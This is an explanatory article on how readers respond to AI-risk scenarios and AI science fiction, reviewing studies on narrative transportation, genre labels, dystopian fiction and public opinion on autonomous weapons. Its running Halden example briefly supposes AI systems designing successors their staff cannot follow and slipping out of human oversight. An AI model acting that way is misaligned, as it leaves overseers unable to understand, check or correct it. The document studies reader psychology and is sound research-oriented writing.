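# How readers engage with AI-risk scenarios and speculative fiction about AI

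## Scenarios, fiction and two ways of reading them

An AI-risk scenario describes one possible course of events in which artificial intelligence (AI) does serious harm or comes close to it. Scenarios usually include dates and a good deal of detail, and their writers offer them as a way to think about the future. Government offices and think tanks produce them, as do novelists and film-makers in a looser sense, and the line between the two kinds is often hard to draw.

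Nearly all of these texts include an AI system with some ability that no present system has. The reader accepts this ability for the sake of the story or argument, without proof that it will ever exist. Such an ability is a *stipulated capability*. People accept stipulated capabilities easily, as they do when they watch a film with a talking robot. It is harder to say how this affects their view of the real world afterwards, and people who care about AI risk have given opposite answers.

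### One machine in four texts

One scenario involves an AI system that can do an AI researcher's entire job, from choosing the question to checking the result, without human help.

A *forecast* is a claim about how likely an event is or when it will happen, and people can score it later. For example, a forecaster might write, "There is a 30% chance that some company has such a system by the end of 2030." The forecaster doesn't stipulate that the system will arrive, so the reader has to decide whether 30% is a sensible number. One common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). This forecaster scores 0.49 if the system arrives in time and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, but a single forecast proves little, so judges average over many.

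A scenario might begin: "In March 2029 the company Halden sets ten thousand copies of the system to work. By June they have designed a successor that nobody on the staff can follow, and in September the government hears of it through a leak." The reader takes the system and its date as given and judges what comes next, such as whether the staff would stop understanding the work within three months and whether the government would be the last to know. Someone who thinks 2029 is far too early can still learn from the answers.

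A philosopher's thought experiment would be shorter: "Suppose a machine could do all AI research. Could its owners still check its work?" It includes no date or company. The reader only has to accept that such a machine is conceivable, so it doesn't matter if the machine is unlikely.

A novelist would start with Marit, the last human on Halden's research staff, who eats lunch alone and has begun to suspect that the machines write her weekly task list to keep her busy. The novelist needs readers to care about Marit. They accept the machines as part of her world while they read, but nobody has promised them that such machines will exist in ours.

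Official writers of scenarios try to distinguish them clearly from forecasts. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' climate panel, describes scenarios as plausible accounts that rest on consistent assumptions and are "neither predictions nor forecasts". *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office (GO-Science), attaches a similar warning to its five futures, which officials can use to test policies. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, describes five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress and interest collapse, to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster. A reader can hardly take each of five incompatible futures in one document for a prediction,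 but has no such help when a document presents only one.

Some scenarios are also forecasts. *AI 2027* is a story with dated events, and its plot points are its authors' best guesses. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it "rigorously researched science fiction". In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, recalls an earlier workshop where everybody was asked to write a short story about what the future might be like. Some wrote timelines with dates, while others invented a character and described a day in her life.

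Even a best guess is unlikely to come true in every detail. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90% likely once the one before it has happened, the chance of all ten is about 35% (0.9^10). Kokotajlo accepts this about his own work, but thinks the real future can still resemble the story in broad outline. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but it also makes the scenario more vivid, and to many readers it seems more likely. In a puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a sketch of a politically engaged woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

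### Genre and distance

Readers usually know what kind of text they have before they start reading. The cover, the publisher's name, a row of graphs or the word "novel" gives them a *genre expectation*, which is a set of assumptions about how true the text will be, how good it will be, and what it is for. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, a review of psychological research on stories, report that people expect nonfiction to be useful and trustworthy, and fiction to be engaging and entertaining. But in one line of experiments, readers who believed a story was true looked more critically at the arguments inside it, at least if they were people who didn't much enjoy hard thinking. So labeling a text as fact can raise both trust and scrutiny, and it is not obvious which effect will be stronger.

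Science fiction is unusual in that people turn to it both for entertainment and to learn about the future. In 2012 an audience at the British Library asked the novelist Iain Banks what might be coming. According to Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, the audience laughed when he told them they were making "the very common mistake" of supposing that a science-fiction writer knows.

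*Affective distance* is how emotionally removed a reader feels from the events. It often increases with distance in years, but not always, and it has little to do with doubt. A person can be certain that the sun will burn out and feel nothing about it, or grieve for a character who never lived. An unfamiliar setting doesn't necessarily create affective distance either. Green and Appel note that people easily become absorbed in situations very different from their own, so a story about a data centre in 2035 need not feel remote to a reader who has never been inside one.

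In a *cool reading*, the reader focuses on mechanism, argument and probability, and feels little emotion. In an *emotional reading*, the reader feels strong fear, pity or excitement, or identifies strongly with a character. The kind of text does not determine how someone reads it. An engineer can check Marit's story for mistakes about computing, and a parent can read a table of forecasts with dread.

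### Transportation

Psychologists measure one form of emotional reading, called *transportation*. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defined it as absorption in a story that takes up the reader's attention, imagery and feeling. Readers rate fifteen statements on a seven-point scale, including "The narrative affected me emotionally" and "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Agreeing with "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative" lowers the total score, which ranges from 15 to 105.

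Green and Brock checked that the scale responded to the story by giving some students a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall. Other students read a version of the same length in which a clown blows bubbles and the girl giggles. Average scores were about 74 for the murder story and about 62 for the clown story.

Most research on persuasion had studied people weighing arguments, who draw on what they already know and think. Green and Brock argued that transported readers focus on the story instead, and for a while lose touch with facts that contradict it. In their view, these readers argue back less, experience the events more as if they had lived them, and may adopt the views of characters they like. In the experiments, students who were more absorbed in the murder story thought afterwards that such violence was more common. But people who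 already fear violence might simply find murder stories more gripping. In the last experiment, which used a different story, Green and Brock told some readers to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, and this reduced both their absorption and the story's effect on their beliefs.

The first experiment also tested the effect of genre. Ninety-seven students read the murder story, some in newspaper columns under the name of an Ohio daily and the rest in the format of a fiction magazine. The label made no difference to how absorbed they were or, on average, to what they believed afterwards. About a third got the label wrong or could not say what it had been. Among those who remembered it, readers of the "fiction" unexpectedly thought stabbings were more common than readers of the "news" did. The label may matter more in stories about a machine that does not exist, because readers know that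 stabbings happen in real life but have less experience by which to judge such a machine.

The scale also transfers poorly to film. In the first study in *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives*, 125 people read or watched the same narrative, and their answers to the scale's items grouped differently for text than for video. Scores for a film and a printed scenario are therefore not strictly comparable.

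### Too little fear, or too much

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, thinks that people enjoy the idea of AI catastrophe too much to be properly afraid of it. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) told his audience that he would describe something both terrifying and likely, and that most of them would find it "kind of cool". He said that if he had convinced them instead that their grandchildren would probably live through a global famine, they would not be thinking how much they liked the talk. "Famine isn't fun," he said. "Death by science fiction, on the other hand, is fun". He admitted that he could not summon the right feeling himself.

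Harris based his argument that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the top of the scale of intelligence. He said that anyone who doubts the conclusion must reject one of these. He also rejected the view that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely.

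If Harris's three assumptions are right, machines will one day be much cleverer than people. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, draws the same conclusion from them, the "inevitability" of superintelligent AI. Catastrophe needs a further premise, which Harris supplied by comparing people with ants. People do not hate ants, but they wipe them out to put up a building, and a machine whose goals differed even slightly from ours might treat us with the same disregard. A listener who accepts the three assumptions but doubts the comparison has a reason for staying calm that is unrelated to enjoyment.

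The comparison with famine also has a weakness. Famines have happened, and most people have seen photographs of them. A listener may feel less about AI because she thinks the disaster is less likely or because she cannot picture it, and Harris offered no measurements that would separate these explanations from his own, that the scenario is fun. The laughter in the hall gives his explanation little support, because all seven laughs marked in the transcript follow his own jokes, the first of which is about Justin Bieber as president of the United States.

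Critics of scenario writing have the reverse worry, that readers mistake invention for prediction and become too frightened. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* and argued that it relied on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting. He cited the Linda puzzle, in which people judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. He also thought the fright would backfire, since investors who believe superintelligence is imminent give more money to the companies racing to build it. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast and newsletter against AI hype, prefers the term "disguised fan fiction". Mike Pearl, who wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios, complains in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone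 Dangerously Viral* that readers think a writer is predicting even when he tells them he is not.

Harris and the critics base their arguments mostly on audiences they have met or imagined. Green and Brock's experiment with a murder story gives the critics a little support, because labeling the story as fiction did not reduce its influence on readers. But those readers did not have to judge whether a machine could exist.

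### Four readers of the same story

How emotionally involved readers become and how much they worry afterwards are separate matters, so a single scale from detached and unconcerned to emotional and panicked can't describe them. For now, *alarm* means more concern or action than the reader's evidence supports. Where nobody can say how much the evidence supports, it can mean only a rise in concern. *Complacency* means less concern or action than the reader's own beliefs about the risk would call for.

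Suppose an insurance analyst checks the Halden scenario step by step. No single step seems absurd to her, so she concludes that the whole scenario is probable and tells her firm to stop selling ten-year policies. She feels no particular emotion while reading. She is alarmed because she has not multiplied the probabilities of the steps, and so overestimates how likely they are to all happen.

An economist reads it just as calmly and puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty. He writes two pages on Halden's electricity bill and never thinks about the matter again. This is complacent by his own estimate, since he pays every year to insure his house against a fire that is far less likely.

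A trainee translator reads the novel, sees herself in Marit and lies awake. The next morning she gives up her course because of this one book. Her reaction is another case of alarm, this time a very emotional one.

Her brother borrows the novel and finishes it in a night. He is thrilled, cries at the end, and urges all his friends to read it. He also believes that something like it will probably happen, but he goes on living as before. Harris had people like him in mind when he complained that they feel excitement where they ought to feel fear.

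Another reader may do nothing because she does not believe the scenario. This is different from complacency. If she has thought about the risk and puts it at one in a million, doing nothing is consistent with her beliefs, even if her estimate is badly wrong. A skeptic can also still be concerned. In 2025 Marcus argued that capable AI agents were years away, but he could not rule out human-level AI within ten years, thought the United States had done almost nothing to prepare, and wanted laws. AI has since improved faster than he expected.

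An observer can't tell the economist from the disbeliever without asking each of them how probable they think the risk is and what response a risk of that size deserves. People who expect the worst and think nothing can be done may also be idle, but it would be strange to call them complacent.

### Feeling, probability, policy and action

Researchers can measure four effects of a story on its readers. They can ask how frightened readers feel, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they would support a law to prevent one. They can also observe what readers do, such as signing a petition, giving money or selling shares. A change in one of these outcomes does not necessarily produce a change in another.

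Readers' feelings can change without their probability estimates changing, because people have feelings about things they know to be untrue. Green and Appel cite a study in which viewers reported similar sadness at films labeled as fiction and films labeled as fact.

Readers who come to think a catastrophe is more likely may not become more supportive of a policy to prevent it. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at *p* and its harm at *L*, and thinks a law would remove a fraction *r* of the risk at a cost *c*. She has reason to support the law when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. If she thinks the law is useless, *r* is zero, and a story that doubles her *p* from 2% to 4% does not change her support. Another story might increase her support without changing *p* by persuading her that the law would work.

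Expressing support for a policy takes much less effort than acting on it. A person can tell a pollster that AI companies should need a licence without spending an evening writing to a member of parliament about it. People can also act without changing their minds about AI. For example, an investor may sell shares because she expects other people to be frightened.

Research on other subjects suggests that stories can affect beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour differently. In one meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that Green and Appel review, statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories changed intentions more. In another, on effects over time, stories influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than other messages did, but had no significant long-term effect on beliefs. Most experiments, though, question people immediately after they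 read, before they have had to act on their intentions. In a third meta-analysis, stories about health had a significant effect when they encouraged prevention or screening, but not when they encouraged people to give up a habit.

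## The same story read as science fiction and as realism

Researchers can test the effect of genre by giving two groups the same story and changing only its setting or its label. They have used this method to ask readers about literary quality or psychiatric patients, and in related work they have asked readers of dystopian novels about rebellion. None of them asked about AI risk, so the results apply to AI scenarios only by analogy, which is closer in some cases than in others.

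### A diner and a space station

Some theorists think literary fiction differs from other fiction because it leaves characters' thoughts unstated, so readers have to work them out. In *The genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2017) tested this idea and also asked whether a science-fiction setting changes how people read. They took a passage of about 1,000 words set in the present day and moved it to a space station by replacing the words for the surroundings. A door became an airlock, and a diner became a mess hall. Some readers of each version also got extra sentences that explained the characters' feelings, such as "He's getting angry." About 150 volunteers took part, according to *Bad Readers or Bad Sci-Fi* (Fenton-Hathaway, 2018).

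The volunteers rated the literary quality of their passage and said how hard they had worked to understand the characters' thoughts and feelings. They also took a comprehension test. In a second experiment, Gavaler and Johnson looked at the effort readers put into the plot and the story's world, meaning its physical and social rules.

Readers of the space-station version rated it lower for literary quality. They put less effort into the characters, about the same into the plot and more into the world, according to OnFiction's *The Lowbrow Status of Science Fiction* (2018). Yet they understood all three less well. They also reported less transportation (absorption in the story) and less empathy, according to a summary by Gavaler that a MetaFilter user posted as *There must be something in books, something we can’t imagine* (2017). Readers who got the extra sentences understood the passage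 better and thought it more literary, but the gap between the two settings remained, which counts against the theory about unstated thoughts.

Gavaler argues that the setting led readers to expect a simple story, and that this expectation "overrode the actual qualities of the story itself" (quoted by Fenton-Hathaway). ArtsJournal's *When Americans Read Science Fiction, They Automatically Assume It’s Stupid* reprints a fuller version, in which Gavaler calls the effect "a self-fulfilling bias". Readers assume that science fiction won't reward careful reading, so they read carelessly and miss things.

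This fits the results for the characters, but not those for the world. Careless readers probably wouldn't have worked harder to understand the space station than other readers did to understand the diner. Perhaps the science fiction readers had less attention left for the characters because the mess hall was unfamiliar and a diner isn't. The setting may also have misled them into studying details like the airlock for clues, which is wasted effort if the plot works just as well in a diner. Several commenters on Gavaler's blog made the related complaint that changing the setting doesn't turn a story into science fiction.

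For their next study, *The literary genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2020) used two versions of a new story that differed by a single word. In one, the narrator's daughter stands behind a bar, polishing a wine glass, and in the other, the narrator's robot does. They also told participants beforehand that the story had either high or low literary merit. The study had 204 participants, according to The Independent's *Scientists behind ‘sci-fi makes you stupid’ study refute original research*.

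This time the two versions did equally well on literary merit and comprehension. Readers put the same effort into the characters and plot of both, but readers of the robot version again put more effort into the story's world. Those who put the most effort into the world were also the most engaged, intellectually and emotionally. This is only a correlation, and people probably make more effort with a story they already like.

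The Independent concluded that only bad science fiction makes people read worse. That is a guess, because Gavaler and Johnson never compared a well-written science-fiction story with a badly written one. Their two studies used different texts. The first had aliens, androids and airlocks, while the second had one robot. They could also have missed a small loss of comprehension, because an experiment with about 100 readers per version will usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but will often miss one half that size.

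Still, the second study counts against the idea that people read badly as soon as they recognize science fiction. The word "robot" alone made readers think harder about the story's world, so they had evidently noticed it, yet they understood the story anyway. Readers put extra effort into the world in both studies, but they understood less only when the researchers had replaced the whole setting. This suggests that the amount of unfamiliar material matters more than the genre.

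If so, writers of AI scenarios should be careful about how much they invent. A novelist who surrounds Marit, Halden's last human researcher, with brain implants, orbital data centres and new slang may leave readers with little attention for her suspicion that her work is pointless. Readers might follow her doubts more easily if she worked in an ordinary office where only her colleagues were strange.

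Extra effort to understand a story's world could be useful when a scenario is meant to support an argument, since the argument usually depends on how the machines and the institutions around them work. But readers in the first study understood the world less well despite trying harder. A reader may think hard about an imaginary data centre and still misunderstand why its owners lost control of it.

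### Fact, fiction and fake

Researchers can test the effect of readers' expectations alone by changing a story's label and keeping every word of the story the same. Changing the setting can't isolate this effect because it also changes the text. Green and Brock found that readers of their murder story were equally absorbed and, on average, equally persuaded whether it looked like news or fiction. They later introduced a story as a dream, and this made no difference either.

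Appel and Malečkar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, considered two explanations. Readers might not attach the meanings to these labels that researchers expect, or the labels might be too weak, since a novel or a dream can contain much truth. They first asked 135 students what they would expect from a news story, a fictional story and a "fake" story, meaning an untrue one intended to deceive. Then they gave 186 British adults one of two stories by the same author. Some read the murder story, introduced as non-fiction, fiction or fake, and the others read an unrelated story. Readers afterwards answered questions about how dangerous psychiatric patients are, because the killer in the murder story is one.

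| Introduction | Trust expected by students (1–5) | Immersion expected by students (1–5) | Absorption of adult readers (1–7) | Adults' belief that patients are dangerous (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 4.15 | 3.50 | 4.41 | 4.79 |
| Fiction | 2.71 | 4.23 | 4.28 | 4.94 |
| Fake | 1.70 | 2.79 | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| Unrelated story | – | – | 4.06 | 3.90 |

The students understood the labels, since they trusted fiction much less than news and expected it to be more absorbing. But among the adults who read the story, those who thought it was fiction were no more absorbed than those who thought it was true, and no less persuaded. Compared with the unrelated story, it raised belief in the danger by 1.12 standard deviations when labelled fiction and by 0.96 when labelled non-fiction. Both effects are large, and the difference between them could easily be chance, as each group had only about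 40 people.

Readers who were told that the story was a deception still feared psychiatric patients more than the control group did, by 0.59 standard deviations. They found the story less absorbing than readers who were told it was fiction, and Appel and Malečkar's analysis suggests that this is why it persuaded them somewhat less. Compared with the non-fiction label, the fake label reduced persuasion only among people who enjoy hard thinking. The murder story most strongly persuaded readers who seek out emotional experiences, whatever its label.

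This also holds for texts other than stories. In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006) had 392 students read a speech that went against their views. Some were told the speech was a real event, and others that it was part of a drama. Students who thought it was real appeared to examine its arguments more critically, but both groups were equally persuaded.

It is less clear how long such effects last. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) reports that claims in a fictional story influenced readers more after a delay than immediately after reading. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. One common explanation is that people remember a claim but forget its source, so a reader might recall a medical claim but forget that it came from a thriller. But Appel and Richter tested only 81 people, and the larger body of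 research that Green and Appel review found no significant long-term effect of stories on beliefs.

Some writers of AI scenarios state that they are not predicting anything. The Citrini memo, a financial scenario about AI, includes such a disclaimer. These disclaimers seem to protect readers less than one might hope, since readers who knew that the murder story was a lie still kept more than half of its effect on their beliefs.

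A label might still matter more for a story about an imaginary machine than for one about a stabbing. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same AI story under several labels and ask how likely they thought the events were.

### Political violence and *The Hunger Games*

Dystopian fiction is closer in subject to AI scenarios than a story about a murder in a mall is. It describes a future society, usually an oppressive one, that readers would not want to live in. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on how dystopian fiction affects political attitudes. They mostly used *The Hunger Games*, a series about a government that makes children kill each other on television.

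The first experiment involved 272 American adults from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group read about 1,700 words from *The Hunger Games* and watched almost 18 minutes of scenes from the films. Another did the same with *Divergent*, in which the state sorts people into factions and a girl who fits several of them is in danger. A control group saw neither story. Everyone used a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always) to rate how justified various actions are if people see a government as unjust.

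On a slider, the average answer for armed rebellion was 22 after *The Hunger Games*, 24 after *Divergent* and 13 in the control group. For violent protest, the averages were 20, 18 and 12. All of these were close to the "never" end. *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, an essay by Jones and Paris in The Critical Flame, says that people who saw the fiction were "8 percentage points more likely" to call such acts justifiable. But the figures are average slider positions, so they don't mean that eight more people in every hundred came to support armed rebellion.

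Jones and Paris then tested whether violent images alone would have the same effect. In the second experiment, with 408 students from 28 colleges, some watched fights and car crashes from the *Fast and Furious* films. These students were not significantly more willing to justify violence than the control group. Students who watched *The Hunger Games* were, and their average score for armed rebellion was 31, compared with 22 in the control group.

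The third experiment compared *The Hunger Games* with news. It involved 293 students at one university, some of whom read and watched reports about the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand, in which police used tear gas and several people died. Students who saw the fiction gave violent protest an average rating of 30, while those who saw the news gave it 23. Jones and Paris infer in Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, that fiction is sometimes more powerful than news about real events.

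The third experiment is the weakest of the three. Students who saw *The Hunger Games* did not differ significantly from those who saw nothing on any of the five actions, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. The pooled results from all three experiments, with 550 people, are stronger evidence of an effect. *The Hunger Games* raised the average for armed rebellion from 20 to 27, violent protest from 21 to 27, property damage from 28 to 34, and cyber-attacks from 30 to 34. The average for civil disobedience, which most people already accepted, hardly changed (74 without the fiction and 73 with it).

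The participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked about the purpose of the study, only 2 of 973 guessed one of the hypotheses. The treatment also didn't have a reliably different effect on people who already knew *The Hunger Games*, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the result.

But the comparison with news doesn't show much about the effect of fiction itself, because the stories differed in other ways. The Thai protesters opposed an elected government, as one of the news articles pointed out, while the government in *The Hunger Games* murders children. A student could find rebellion more justified in the second case regardless of which was real. The news reports also had no heroine and no resolution. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated their interest at 54 for the news and 68 for the fiction, and how inspired they felt at 18 for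 the news and 45 for the fiction. A fairer test would present the same story of rebellion as fiction to some readers and as history to others, and the label experiments suggest that the two groups would respond similarly.

Fear seems to have had little to do with the change in attitudes. In the first experiment, viewers of *The Hunger Games* rated their fear at 7 out of 100, and viewers of *Divergent* at 3. They felt far more inspired (41 and 43) and determined (53 and 51). *The Hunger Games* also upset people more than *Divergent* did, but the two had similar effects on attitudes to violence. People who worry that AI stories will frighten the public may therefore be focusing on the wrong emotion, at least where a story has heroes who fight back.

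Jones and Paris found no sign that dark fiction makes people cynical about politics, although many critics expect it to. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in politicians averaged 39 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about two points. People who saw the fiction were no less willing to sign petitions or contact their representatives. They also felt no less able to influence politics, though only the third experiment measured this. Support for open debate rose slightly, from 77 to 81.

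So a story can change what readers think people are justified in doing about a danger without changing their trust in politicians. Similarly, an AI scenario such as the Halden story might convince a reader that employees should leak secrets or that protesters should block a data centre, without making the reader think a catastrophe is any more likely.

No one knows whether AI scenarios have this effect, and it probably depends on the plot. *The Hunger Games* has a cruel government and a girl who defies it, so readers can easily see whom to blame and what to do. In many AI scenarios, well-meaning people gradually lose control of a machine, and there may be nobody to rebel against. Jones and Paris also questioned people right after the films, and they warn in *The Critical Flame* that the lessons may not last and that people don't necessarily act on them.

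## The Terminator and the campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. In 2013 a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty against such weapons. The name brings to mind *The Terminator* (1984), in which Skynet, a military computer system at war with humanity, sends a machine in human form back from 2029 to kill the mother of a future resistance leader.

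Both sides in the debate assumed that such films drive public opinion. The campaigners hoped the name would attract attention, and their opponents called it scaremongering. The politics blog Duck of Minerva quotes Gregory McNeal of Forbes accusing Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, of "scare tactics". The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondering whether people would fear these machines if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films.

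Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, agreed that stories are powerful but thought people were telling the wrong ones. In "Don't Be Scared of Killer Robots", a 2018 New York Times article, he called the killer robot story "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence the decisions people make about real systems.

### How campaigners used science fiction

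Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that, judging by her conversations, campaigners had chosen the phrase "killer robots" mainly to interest the media. This seems to have worked, as The Economist ran an article called "Terminator or Robocop?" and a Wall Street Journal blog published "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter observed that most comparisons with science fiction came from journalists and independent bloggers rather than the campaign's own organisations.

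But the campaigners did sometimes refer to films. In 2014 their coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Some of the references to films had little to do with persuading the public. Carpenter noticed that people on opposite sides joked about science fiction with each other. She thought the jokes eased arguments that might otherwise have become hostile, and made the participants feel they belonged to the same nerdy group.

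In 2017 two supporters of a ban, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, showed their own film, *Slaughterbots*, at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva. In the film, which lasts less than eight minutes, an executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. At the end Russell appears as himself and warns that the necessary technologies already exist.

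*Slaughterbots* has little in common with *The Terminator*. Its drones never rebel, and they kill the people they were built to kill. The technology it assumes is also modest, since viewers only have to accept that somebody could combine existing parts cheaply and in large numbers. Scharre disputed even this, arguing that governments would develop defences and that terrorists would struggle to obtain such swarms. Millions of people have watched the film online, but the view count doesn't measure how many of them changed their minds.

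### A survey of 1,000 Americans

In 2013 Carpenter tested the accusation of scaremongering by having the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about machines that choose their own targets. Half read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots", but the wording made almost no difference to their answers. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55% opposed the weapons and 53% supported the campaign to ban them.

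Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, varying the wording ("killer robots" or "autonomous weapons") and the order of the questions. Half the sample first said which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list, then gave their views on the weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. If films make people afraid of these weapons, a reminder of the films just before the question might increase opposition.

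Neither manipulation had a significant effect in the full sample. The wording result may not be independent of Carpenter's earlier one, because Young and Carpenter describe the earlier work as an exploratory analysis and may have used the same answers.

Two groups of 500 are large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. When opinion is evenly split, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about six percentage points either way. The phrase "killer robots" might therefore have added two or three points to the opposition without a detectable difference in the results, but it can hardly have created a majority against the weapons.

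The result for reminders is harder to interpret. Ticking a film's name on a list is a much weaker experience than watching the film, and the Terminator films had been part of American culture for decades before the survey. If they had already made everyone more fearful, a reminder might add nothing. Young and Carpenter's experiment can't be used to answer Scharre's question about a world without the films, because all the participants lived in a society that already had them.

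### The science fiction fans

Young and Carpenter did find that people who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the questions about films first, though this reminder had an effect only on the most devoted viewers.

This makes some sense, because people can only be reminded of something they already know. Kiersey and Neumann argue in E-International Relations that the better people know a genre, the stronger their expectations of it, so fans notice its conventions more than others do. A fan who reads the words "The Matrix" may recall a whole plot about machines that enslave people, while someone who has only heard of the film recalls only its title.

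But effects in small subgroups are often unreliable. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 respondents were devoted viewers, and 50 of them saw the film questions first. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups of 50 would be about 20 percentage points. If the reminder increased opposition by five points, the researchers would usually find no significant effect. When they did find a significant increase, it would be about 20 points or more, so they would overestimate the effect at least fourfold.

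The risk of a false positive grows with the number of subgroups that researchers examine. If they divide viewers into five levels of devotion and test each at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of finding at least one significant effect even if the reminder does nothing. Researchers can guard against this by naming the subgroup in advance and by testing whether the effect on fans differs significantly from the effect on everyone else. Finding that one effect is significant and the other isn't doesn't show that the two differ. A second survey that recruited several hundred fans would give better evidence than any further analysis of the first.

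The finding that fans were more opposed in general has a different weakness, because people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch. The films may have made fans wary of armed machines, or people who already worry about technology may enjoy films about it.

### Other reasons to oppose the weapons

When respondents explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that the opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Carpenter's 2013 survey also found that opposition was highest among highly educated people, well-informed people and members of the military. This is evidence against the idea that the public has simply confused a film with a real weapons programme.

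Other experiments have changed people's attitudes by changing what they believe about the weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that Americans' views depend significantly on whether they think autonomous weapons make more mistakes than weapons under human control. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support in American experiments varies with the context, and that many of them describe attacks on terrorists, which may make approval look higher than it is. The political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts that the public opposes the weapons in principle, but asks in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) how far this opposition would survive the arguments politicians are likely to make.

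People's worries about killer robots might also influence which films they focus on. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) points out that Hollywood has told many kinds of stories about lethal robots, including some in which the robots behave well. She suspects that people pick out the stories about robot uprisings because they are already uneasy about machines that kill. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, offers a simpler reason in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argues that people draw on fiction to think about the end of the world because history offers them so few examples.

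### Sixty students in Budapest

Opinion polls can show whether people oppose a technology, but they show little about how people draw on the films they remember. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

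The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. About a third used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would understand. One described her negative future as "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversations, including one who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

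Most of the students did not expect these futures to happen. Two considered science fiction highly realistic and six considered it completely unrealistic. The rest typically thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and often put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to how relentlessly negative the films seemed.

The students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare and education but seldom explained what daily life would be like. When they gave details, they tended to describe slightly better versions of things they already had, such as smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures with AI.

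But films may not be the main cause, because disaster is easier to describe than contentment in most kinds of story. Many more people have read Dante's *Inferno* than his *Paradiso*, and one of the students said that a world where everyone is satisfied offers little drama. To show that films cause the gap, researchers would have to compare these students with people who had seen fewer dystopias, or give some students a detailed story about a good future and then repeat the interview.

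Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. People evidently don't always notice where their ideas come from. This weakens Young and Carpenter's argument, which relies on the reasons people gave in their survey, because someone might get a worry from a film and later describe it as a moral principle.

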